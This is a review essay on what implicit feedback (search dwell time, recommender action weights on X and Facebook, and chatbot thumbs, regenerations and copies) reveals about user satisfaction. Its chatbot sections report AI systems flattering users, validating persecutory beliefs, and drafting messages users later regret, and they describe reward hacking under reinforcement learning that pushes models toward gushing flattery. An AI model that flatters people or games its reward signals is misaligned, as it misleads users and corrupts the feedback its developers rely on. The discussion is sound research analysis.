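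Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, studied differences between pages. Two of their examples contradict the 30-second rule, which counts a searcher as satisfied if they stay on a page at least that long. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and the researchers' judges considered them dissatisfied. Another, judged satisfied, spent 19 seconds on an easy page about what to serve with chicken parm.

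Kim and colleagues used 91,000 clicks from a commercial search engine to estimate the dwell time beyond which a user was more likely to be satisfied with a click than dissatisfied. This threshold was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderately difficult ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. It also varied by topic, at about 210 seconds for technical help with computers and much less for shopping. The researchers used page length as one feature to predict dwell times for new pages, but did not give separate thresholds for long and short pages.

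These thresholds are so far above 30 seconds partly because the researchers used equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas judges rated 83 percent of clicks in an ordinary sample as satisfied. When most visitors are satisfied, a shorter visit is enough to make satisfaction the better guess. The differences between easy and difficult pages are therefore more informative than the number of seconds.

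Kim and colleagues then tried to predict the judges' ratings of 3,204 clicks, half of them rated as satisfied. Using dwell time alone, they were right 56.8 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. Accuracy rose to 70.0 percent when they also used how long satisfied and dissatisfied people typically spend on that kind of page. Information about the query and the page, without dwell time, gave 73.7 percent, and combining it with the adjusted dwell times gave 80.9 percent.

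The time a person spends on a page after clicking means little unless we know what they were reading. Adjusting for the page doesn't account for differences between readers. If Ann reads twice as fast as Ben, she will look less satisfied with every page they both enjoy. The "satisfied" labels also came from judges who looked at the searches afterwards, so they may miss people who were satisfied in unusual ways.

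### When no click is good news

Someone looking for the tallest mountain in New York may see its name in the extract under the first result and leave without clicking. Researchers call this good abandonment, because the results page answered the question. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Abualsaud studied bad abandonment, which looks identical in a click log but happens when people leave because the results are poor.

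Chapelle and Zhang's model treats everyone who doesn't click as unsatisfied, although they suggested changing this. Some later click models include a chance that the extract answers the question. Under a model that leaves this out, a search engine that starts showing the weather forecast above its results could appear to be getting worse, because fewer people need to click. Hides by Facebook's superhiders were misleading in a similar way, since the number of hides rose as the feed improved.

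The next query can help distinguish good abandonment from bad. *Beyond Clicks* found that a similar query soon afterwards, for example within five minutes, suggests dissatisfaction. A model that used only queries predicted satisfaction more accurately than models based on clicks, and a model that used both was the most accurate. Kim and colleagues used the same idea to label their 91,000 clicks. But people also search again because the first answer interested them, as when someone learns the mountain's name and wants to know its height. And a person who doesn't search again may have found the answer or given up.

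### Which differences between users remain?

Standard click models correct for a result's position, and the more detailed ones also correct for what appeared above it. They usually treat everyone who types the same query as one average searcher, even though searchers differ in which pages they want, how far down the list they look, and how they behave when they are satisfied.

People can want very different things even when they type the same one-word query. Chapelle and Zhang found that their model's preferences differed from the editors' on 20 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreements came from queries such as "adobe", where the company's home page seemed the most relevant result but most people clicked the link to its Acrobat Reader software.

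An intent-aware click model treats such a query as a mixture of purposes. If i is the searcher's purpose and q is the query, the attractiveness of a result becomes

$$\alpha(a, q) = \sum_i P(i \mid q)\,\alpha(a, i)$$

Suppose 70 percent of the people who search for "adobe" want Acrobat Reader and 30 percent want the home page, and that each clicks only on the page they want. An ordinary click model gives the two pages attractiveness scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and ranks Acrobat Reader first for everybody. An intent-aware model can do better for someone who has just looked up Adobe's share price, because that person is more likely to want the home page. A click means "this looks like what I need" for both groups, so the model corrects for a difference in what people want rather than in how they express it.

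A personalised click model can also account for differences in how people search. Chapelle and Zhang used the same perseverance, γ, for all users, but noted that giving each user their own would be better. A γ of 0.9 fitted their data best. If the first four results don't satisfy a searcher, the chance that they examine the fifth is γ⁴, or about 66 percent. For an impatient person with a γ of 0.5, it is about 6 percent. Under the pooled model, the fifth result would often be counted as rejected by this person, when they had almost certainly never seen it.

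Estimating these numbers separately for each person takes a lot of data, and most people search for a given thing only a few times. A personalised model can fill the gaps with data from people who click in similar ways. But people can click in similar ways for different reasons, so some of the ambiguity returns.

*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* deals most directly with communication style. Using logs from a large commercial search engine, the researchers confirmed that searchers differ in how they behave when satisfied and when dissatisfied. They then built separate models for individuals and for groups of searchers, and both kinds predicted satisfaction more accurately than a single model for everyone. With such a model, a search engine could learn that 20 seconds on a page is as good a sign of satisfaction for Ann as 40 seconds is for Ben.

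## What goes wrong when a recommender reads every user's click the same way?

Unlike a search engine, a recommender system has no query to work from, so it has to infer what people want from their past actions, usually by the same rules for everyone. Platforms need such rules because their real goals are too vague to calculate with. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal like keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show a particular person next.

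### Turning actions into preferences

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky separated what a user seems to prefer from how confident the system should be about it. If user x has watched programme a n times, the preference p is 1 when n is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is c = 1 + αn, where α is a constant. The model then looks for predictions p̂ that minimise

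$$\sum_{x,a} c_{xa}\,(p_{xa} - \hat{p}_{xa})^2$$

plus a penalty that discourages it from fitting accidents in the data. With α set to 40, a programme that someone never watched has a weight of 1, one they watched once has a weight of 41, and one they watched ten times has a weight of 401. The low weight on unwatched programmes makes sense, because people haven't heard of most of them. But α is the same for every user, so a parent who plays one album every night to get a child to sleep looks like its greatest fan.

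Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, short for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, objected to labelling untouched items 0 at all. Those are the very items that the system will later have to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly would give every one of them a 0. They trained on pairs instead. If a user has acted on item a but not on item b, the method assumes that the user prefers a. Each item gets a score s for each user, and the model sets the probability of that preference to

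$$P(x \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x,a) - s(x,b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training draws pairs at random and adjusts the scores to make the assumed preferences more probable.

A recommender that assumes a user prefers a clicked item to an unclicked one can be wrong about either item. The user may have clicked the first for some reason other than liking it, and may never have seen the second. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Learning with Extremely Sparse Feedback for Recommendation*, consider the second error far more harmful, because untouched items vastly outnumber the others and the user would have liked some of them. They worked with the video app Kuaishou. Full-screen video feeds have no clicks to record, so the only feedback is how soon each person swiped to the next video.

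As with comparisons within one search, a user's general readiness to click cancels out, but heavy clickers still dominate the training. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, a user with one click supplies 9,999 pairs of a clicked and an unclicked item, while a user with 100 clicks supplies 990,000. Matrix factorisation, a common way to calculate the scores, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and an item's numbers are the same for everybody. If the heaviest clickers click for unusual reasons, they therefore change how items score for users who click for ordinary reasons.

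### One set of weights for every feed

Large platforms usually record many kinds of action, so they have to decide how much each one counts. X is an unusually good example because it has published its code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the system behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026. X released the weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian article whose title means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like".

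A copy of the documentation on Mintlify gives the formula. In the notation used here, the score of post a for user x is

$$S(a, x) = \sum_k w_k\, P(y = k \mid a, x)$$

P(y = k | a, x) is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and w_k is the weight of that action. The model estimates the probabilities from the user's own history, but the weights do not depend on x. Using the same weights for everyone assumes that an action means the same thing whoever takes it.

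JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. The negative weights in this selection come from an August report by Social Media Today.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Pressing "Not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The large negative weights partly make up for how rarely people take actions such as reporting a post. A one in 10,000 chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023, and a 5 percent chance of a like is enough to cancel that.

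If X wanted to rank posts purely by how satisfied each user would be, probability theory would dictate the weights. Counting "no action" as one of the responses, expected satisfaction is

$$E[r \mid a, x] = \sum_k P(y = k \mid a, x)\; E[r \mid y = k, a, x]$$

The last factor is how satisfied this user is, on average, when they respond to this post in this way. A shared weight replaces this with the same number for everyone. X's weights don't reflect satisfaction alone, though. Social Media Today interprets the high value of a copied link as a way to get X posts shared elsewhere.

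A heavy penalty makes sense for a user who presses "Not interested" only on posts they dislike. But some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed pressed a button with that name to break up a repetitive feed. A 1 percent chance that such a person will press it lowers a post's score by 0.43, and offsetting that would take an 86 percent chance of a like. The feed would then hold back posts that the person might have enjoyed a week later.

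The weights also change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after an earlier release in 2023. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, shows the penalty for "Not interested" going from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December. Each adjustment changes how much a click on the button counts for every user at once, although no user has changed what they mean by it.

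X does make some allowance for context. By Mick's reading, a reply between two people who follow each other is worth 20 points. He also reads new code as removing the credit for predicted replies from posts written to bait people into replying, though he could not confirm that X had switched this on. These rules depend on the relationship and the post, but not on how a particular person tends to use replies.

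### Do clicks and replies mean the same thing for everyone?

People sometimes click on things they expect to dislike. Maghakian and colleagues cite a 2018 study of online news reading by Lu, Zhang and Ma, in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time. If this means that 15 percent of clicks went to such articles, a recommender that counts every click as a success is wrong about at least one click in seven. If it means that people opened 15 percent of the disliked articles they came across, the error rate depends on how many of those they saw. Either way, the figure is an average. Everyone may occasionally click on articles they dislike, in which case the recommender could compensate by giving clicks less weight. Or a few people may constantly read columnists they dislike, in which case no single weight would suit both them and other users.

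Groups of users also differ in how often they give feedback. Maghakian and colleagues cite the study in which older users clicked on recommendations at more than three times the rate of younger ones, and a 2017 study by Khan, which found that men were more likely than women to click "dislike" on YouTube videos. Men and women could differ in communication style, or men might watch worse videos or be harder to please.

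Differences in how often users click don't by themselves spoil a feed like X's, even if they reflect style rather than taste. If Ben is a tenth as likely as Ann to take any action, all his scores are a tenth of hers and his posts stay in the same order. Problems arise when people differ in their mix of actions. Suppose a man and a woman have identical tastes and like posts equally often, but he presses the dislike button on half the posts that annoy him and she presses it on a tenth. The same weights will steer him away from potentially annoying posts much more strongly than her, so she'll see more posts that annoy her.

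The best recent evidence on groups comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users of X in late 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured how closely the values associated with each kind of action correlated with the participants' own priorities. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings of values agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

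| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes are about as informative about Democrats' values as about Republicans'. Replies are almost unrelated to what people value, and for Democrats the relationship is very slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues also found that the accounts people followed tended to share their values (a correlation of 0.30), while the feed tended to promote values opposed to theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

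Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to argue with posts they object to, the system treats those replies as interest, and the feed shows them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and the evidence about replies is thin, because replies made up only 6.8 percent of the 961 actions by 149 people, which would be about 65. The difference between the parties may also have little to do with their style of replying. If Republicans see more posts they agree with on X, they will reply to more of them, even if both groups are equally inclined to argue.

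### Why Facebook stopped rewarding anger

Facebook also had to choose weights for its Reactions, such as Love and Angry. It made each one worth five likes, as Merrill and Oremus reported in The Washington Post in 2021. A thousand Angry reactions therefore raised a post's score as much as a thousand Love reactions.

Readers who press Angry on the same post can be angry about different things. When a local paper reports that a hospital is closing, one reader is angry about the closure and glad the paper covered it. Another is angry with the paper, which she thinks has campaigned against the hospital for years, and would be happy never to see it again. A third knows that the hospital is only moving and is annoyed that the post is misleading. Facebook's positive weight on Angry was roughly right for the first reader but should have been negative for the other two. In a simulation of Facebook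 news, Maghakian and colleagues treated Angry as a sure sign of dissatisfaction, which would be right for the second and third readers but wrong for the first.

Facebook later gave more weight to comments, hoping to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the platform had become an angrier place instead. Comments have the same weakness as the Angry button, since people write them to quarrel as well as to chat. Shares may not be much better. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents.

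In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of Angry to zero. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. Other posts apparently held their attention just as well as the angry ones had. But a weight of zero still treats every Angry click the same way, ignoring the reader who was grateful for the news about the hospital along with the two who weren't.

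### When people's clicks conflict with their own wishes

A person's clicks can also be a poor guide to what that person wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, keeping them hidden as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. They then showed each user the two sets mixed in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

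People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier, a much larger difference than either difference in ratings.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their answers to that question. The resulting top ten was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. Giving people what they ask for therefore has its own drawback, at least with so few tweets to choose from, because they see less from the other side.

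The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge about twenty tweets in a row, which people don't normally do. Some may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political arguments. A preference for calmer tweets in a survey is good evidence of what people think they should see, but somewhat weaker evidence of what would satisfy them.

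*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this sort of conflict mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. A visit works as follows:

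1. The user looks at a post.
2. With probability p, the post appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes straight on to the next one.
3. Otherwise the reflective side decides. After each post there is a probability q that it still wants more, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.
4. Before opening the app at all, the reflective side weighs up the whole visit, including the posts it knows it will look at on impulse.

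Let v be the average value of a post that the reflective side wants, and let 1 be the value of spending the same time on something else. As long as visiting is worthwhile, these assumptions imply that

$$\text{posts viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-1}{1-q} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The term p/(1 − p) is the average number of posts the user looks at after they would have liked to stop. These extra posts make visits longer and less worthwhile.

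For example, suppose v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten posts on average. With p at 0.5, they look at 11 posts and gain 4. If the platform finds more tempting posts and p rises to 0.8, they look at 14 and gain only 1. Once p passes about 0.83, the expected benefit is negative and they stop visiting. Until then, the platform's engagement figures would keep improving.

If the posts became more rewarding instead, so that the user wanted 13 of them, visits would also grow from 11 posts to 14, but the gain would rise from 4 to 5.5. A platform cannot tell from the length of the visit which improvement it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms collect at least a little other evidence about which kind of content they have.

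In the model, the reflective side is assumed to be right about what the person wants. That is easy to accept for crisps, but harder for someone who sincerely believes they should be watching lectures and spends an enjoyable evening watching otter videos instead.

A conflict within one person is a separate problem from differences in how people use the buttons. Ann may click on celebrity gossip and wish she hadn't. Even if a system served only Ann and had learned exactly how she uses every button, its designers would still have to decide whether r stands for how she feels now or how she will feel tomorrow. Communication style can vary even among people who never regret anything. A superhider who hides a post they enjoyed has no inner conflict. If everyone had the same trouble with gossip, the platform could lower its weight for everyone, but that would not help the superhider.

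In practice the two problems overlap. Kleinberg and colleagues note in a footnote that the conflict differs between people, since some can't stop eating nuts and others can. A click on gossip may be a lapse for Ann and a considered choice for Ben. The Twitter audit's main results are averages, so they show a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want, but not how much that gap varies between people.

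### The case for treating everyone alike

A good statistical reason for pooling is that most people give a platform very little to learn from. Epstein and colleagues recorded 1,023 people looking at 31,536 posts, but the 961 actions they could analyse came from 149 of those people. Hardly anyone presses "Not interested" often enough to reveal a personal habit.

A rough calculation shows how much data personal weights would need. Suppose that 80 percent of likes express approval on average, and that this share varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A platform that uses 80 percent for everyone will typically be off by 10 points, while one that estimates each user's share from five likes whose meaning it knows will typically be off by 17. The personal estimate becomes more accurate only after about 15 such likes, and a log doesn't record what any like meant.

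Averaging across users can also serve them well when the weights draw on several actions. Maghakian and colleagues tested their personalised method in an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, comparing it with a single set of weights that the company's engineers had tuned by hand for everyone. Any differences in clicks, likes and dislikes could have been due to chance. This is respectable evidence for pooling feedback carefully, but the comparison counted each click, like and dislike the same for all users, so it could have missed an improvement for people who use the buttons differently.

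Platforms can also improve a shared rule with other evidence, such as predicted survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use those predictions in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep coming back. Platforms can do this without working out what each person means by a like.

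Inside companies, the most persuasive evidence probably comes from A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version and the rest keep the old one. Twitter's own tests showed that people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. Because users were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the ranking caused the extra time, but not that the time was well spent, as the example of the 14 posts shows. When a company scores versions by users' feedback actions, the result also depends on what the company assumes those actions mean. Superhiders hide more as their feeds improve, so a test that counted every hide as a failure would have led Facebook to undo its fix for them.

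## What do thumbs and regenerations tell a chatbot's developer?

A search engine's log shows which results people opened and which they passed over. A chatbot usually gives a single answer that people read on the spot, so its developer has no such choices to study and has to learn from what people do next. They might click thumbs up or thumbs down, ask for another version, copy the text, type a new message or close the window. Programmers can also accept suggested code into their work. Each of these actions can follow a good answer or a bad one.

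| Action | Why a satisfied person might do it | Why a dissatisfied person might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | To approve of the answer | To end a disappointing conversation politely |
| Thumbs down | To object to one detail of a useful answer | To reject the answer |
| Regenerate | To collect another version | To replace a bad answer |
| Copy | To use the text | To check it elsewhere, or show someone the mistake |
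| Continue | To go on to the next step | To correct the answer or ask again |
| Leave | They have what they needed | They have given up |
| Accept code | To keep it | To try it out before rewriting it |

These reasons are unlikely to be equally common. Researchers know a fair amount about thumbs, but very little about regenerating and copying.

### Who presses a thumb?

Only 1 to 3 percent of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down, according to an estimate quoted in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). A popular chatbot still collects many ratings, and they can be useful. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used feedback on false answers, collected through ChatGPT's interface, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up.

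The ratings have selection bias, though, because people choose whether and when to give them. Anthropic keeps rated conversations with its chatbot Claude for longer than others, and *Who's in Charge?* draws on 563,612 of them. In October 2024, 75.7 percent of the ratings were thumbs up. The share dipped to 72.8 percent in December and rose to 83.7 percent by October 2025.

Claude's answers may well have improved over that year, but a change in who gives ratings could produce similar figures. Suppose that 90 percent of answers satisfy people throughout the year, and that people give a thumbs up to 1 percent of those answers and a thumbs down to 3 percent of the disappointing ones. Then 75 percent of all ratings are positive. If people later give a thumbs down to only 1.75 percent of the disappointing answers, the positive share rises to 84 percent, even though the answers are no better.

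The share of rated conversations about software development shrank, while the share about subjects such as relationships and mental health grew. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people may have had fewer basic failures to complain about as the models improved. It also warns against comparing rates in the rated conversations with rates in Claude's ordinary traffic.

An A/B test avoids much of this problem, because random assignment should put similar numbers of habitual complainers in both groups. Random assignment can't help when the developer compares one month with another, or Ann with Ben.

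### Thumbs up for harmful conversations

People can also be pleased with a conversation that leaves them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

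Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. People may like answers that agree with them or make decisions for them. But the researchers couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, which they might have liked even better. Someone who confides in a chatbot about a divorce may also be more likely to give a thumbs up than someone debugging a spreadsheet, although the researchers found consistent patterns across topics.

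The researchers then looked at conversations that showed signs of actual harm. People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average, while people who had acted against their own values, or adopted moral views that weren't really theirs, gave far fewer. This fits the obvious explanation that people can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. But the researchers generally counted the second kind of harm only when the user expressed regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings.

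A thumbs up is therefore better evidence of how someone felt when they pressed it than of whether the answer was good for them. The difference hardly matters when they will soon test the answer, as with a recipe, but it matters much more when they may never test it, as with a theory about the neighbours.

### What Meta found in its own thumbs

Meta has published the most detailed account of what thumbs mean to a chatbot company. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers trained separate models to predict five things a user might do after an answer: send a love emoji, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Each model took as input the character's instructions, the conversation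 so far and the latest answer.

The engineers found four problems, the first of which was timing. People often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that came later. Suppose someone asks for help planning a weekend away, and the chatbot asks whether they would prefer the coast or the mountains. They reply, receive a good plan and give it a thumbs up. The log shows a thumbs up for the plan but none for the question that made it possible. As a result, Meta's thumbs models favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

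People also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these ratings may become biased toward pleasantries. Han and colleagues had noticed that people used hearts the same way on Meta's chatbot. Nie and colleagues connect this habit with the sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

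The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down also varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose the ratio is nine to one for role-play and two to one for images. A model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes an answer good. The ratios alone can't show whether the images are worse or role-players rate more generously.

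Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest answer, because someone who has just written that they love the story so far will probably like the next instalment too. Nie and colleagues present all four problems as observations from their own product and don't estimate how much each one distorted the ratings.

### Why Meta used thumbs to choose examples

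Meta did not discard the thumbs. In a small study, predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation agreed closely with the company's main reward model, which had learned from comparisons by trained annotators. The engineers kept those two signals and used them in a process called rejection sampling:

1. They take a recent message from a user.
2. A model writes several possible answers.
3. The main reward model scores the answers, and the predicted thumbs and continuations serve as additional scores.
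4. If the best answer scores highly enough, it becomes a training example for the next version.

They decided not to use thumbs directly in reinforcement learning, the repeated scoring and adjusting that Han and colleagues used with hearts. The model can learn to exploit flaws in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's answers end in gushing flattery, and the scores always favour those answers. Rejection sampling that keeps the best of eight answers would raise the share of flattering ones to about 15 percent. Reinforcement learning could keep pushing it towards 100 percent, because each round starts from a model that already flatters more. Rejection sampling limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, especially if a company repeats it for every new version. Meta's engineers therefore also checked whether features such as length and emojis influenced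 which answers they accepted.

The shortcut based on the kind of conversation also does less harm in rejection sampling. All the candidates answer the same message, so a general tendency for role-play to receive thumbs up doesn't help to choose between them. In reinforcement learning, however, a model might learn to raise its score by making an ordinary request feel more like a romance.

Meta became more cautious after version 12 failed, though thumbs were not the main cause of the failure. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 percent. In a week-long public test, the number of days people used version 12 barely changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by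 2.9 percent.

Nie and colleagues mainly blame overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual answers to which the reward model gave high but unreliable scores. They now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. The predicted thumbs and continuations would probably not have revealed the problem, since their scores also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

Meta judged each version by how much people used it, which is a reasonable test of whether the training worked for a product meant to entertain. But usage can't show what users meant by their thumbs up or down, because a chatbot that flatters people as they leave may also bring them back the next day.

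### Why do people press regenerate?

No published study seems to have measured how often people regenerate an answer for each possible reason. The evidence consists of help pages, forum complaints and studies of similar behaviour.

The obvious reason to regenerate a response is dissatisfaction, and Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* recommends the button for answers that fall short of expectations. But the icon it describes offers three choices: "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A user who picks "More Concise" may think the answer is correct but too long. If the log records all three as regenerations, the developer can't tell which one the user chose.

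Other people regenerate answers because they want variety. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that earlier versions of answers have started to disappear. They had always regenerated answers to get several versions and choose the best. A novelist who works this way might generate five names for a character and use the second. A developer who counts every regeneration as a rejection would wrongly conclude that the novelist disliked the first four names, even though the novelist chose one of them.

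The forum complaint also shows how a design change could alter what pressing the button means. As long as ChatGPT keeps the old answers, people can ask for another without risk of losing one they like. If pressing the button deleted the current answer, people who liked it would have a good reason not to press. The remaining presses would then be stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, even though nobody's taste in answers had changed.

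Users sometimes press the regenerate button for reasons unrelated to the answer. In another forum thread, *Regenerate Response Not Working*, users describe clicking repeatedly because the function was broken, one of them after five days of trouble. If the system recorded those clicks, a single fault could look like a long series of rejections.

Curiosity is harder to document as a reason for clicking. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answering multiple-choice questions could press a button to see an AI's prediction. Some pressed it for help and others to confirm their own answer. One participant was especially curious about the maths questions because the AI often got them wrong. The button didn't rate or regenerate answers, but this example shows that interest in an AI's answers can rise where the answers are worse.

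People also repeat requests by typing them again. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani, 2024) notes that this, like repeating a search, is often a sign of dissatisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts two examples in the same category. One user asked again for phone wallpaper ideas, adding only the word "Best", and had probably been disappointed. Another had received 40 themes for a children's summer camp and asked for 20 more. That user may have disliked the first 40 or liked them enough to want 60.

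Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how, in 2023, OpenAI asked people who regenerated a ChatGPT answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. A reply gives the developer a direct comparison of two answers to the same question. But if the novelist says the second name is better, the first may still have been good.

### Does using an answer mean that it was good?

Copying an answer takes a little effort and suggests that someone has a use for it, so it looks like stronger evidence than a thumb. Nobody seems to have published research on how well copying predicts satisfaction, and the link probably depends heavily on the task. People have to copy an email to send it, but they can learn the capital of France without copying anything. A model trained to get its answers copied might therefore learn to favour writing emails over answering questions, much as Meta's models learned to recognise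 role-play.

A person can also use an answer and then wish they hadn't. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some felt the words had not been their own. These messages would probably count as successes in a log of copied text. Such cases were very rare, so we can learn little from them about the average copy, but mistakes in them mattered a great deal.

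Accepting a code suggestion raises a similar problem. Mozannar and colleagues studied programmers using an AI assistant and found that some accept a suggestion so they can look at the code properly, and only judge it afterward.

Suppose Ann reads every code suggestion carefully and accepts 20 percent, all of which she keeps. Ben accepts 60 percent and then deletes two thirds of those. Both keep 20 percent of the suggestions, but Ben's acceptance rate is three times as high. The assistant's developer could instead measure how much of the suggested code remains an hour later. That would correct for Ben's habit, but it would also count good code as a failure whenever a programmer deleted it because their plans had changed.

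### Does continuing mean that the last answer was good?

Meta treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign that its characters were engaging. That makes sense for a companion chatbot, but much less for one helping someone fix a printer. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that longer and more repetitive troubleshooting conversations went with lower satisfaction. Difficult problems may cause both the length and the dissatisfaction. Even so, a developer who rewarded long troubleshooting conversations would tend to reward the less satisfying ones.

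A user's next message can help show whether they were satisfied. When Nam and colleagues labelled conversations with Google's coding assistant, they counted a cheerful request to add comments to a function as satisfaction and a complaint about an overlooked case as dissatisfaction. They also needed a "cannot judge" label for messages that gave too little evidence either way. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that even clear written feedback is hard to learn from.

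Many people don't complain about a bad answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected 511 unsatisfactory answers from 107 users, along with the users' accounts of what had gone wrong. People often did nothing about the problem in their next message. When they did try, 72 percent of the problems remained unresolved. Today's chatbots are much better, so that figure is out of date, but people may still move on from a bad answer without saying so.

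Users who knew less about language models were more likely to do nothing or to reuse the same prompt, so more knowledgeable users would leave clearer evidence of their dissatisfaction. A system that used complaints as its main sign of failure could rate beginners as more satisfied when they were only less able to explain what was wrong. Improvements would then tend to favour the people who already got the most out of the chatbot.

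Aliannejadi and colleagues point out that leaving a chatbot, like leaving a page of search results, can mean success or failure. The last message sometimes helps to tell the two apart, but a user who leaves without comment gives no such clue. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes undergraduates who signed off with "ok thank you!" and others who protested "thats still wrong". Such protests were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop.

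Most conversations are also very short, whatever people think of the answers. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. People sent another message after 17.6 percent of first replies and 73.5 percent of later ones. Leaving after one answer is therefore normal, but it may deserve more attention when someone leaves after the fifth, which is less common.

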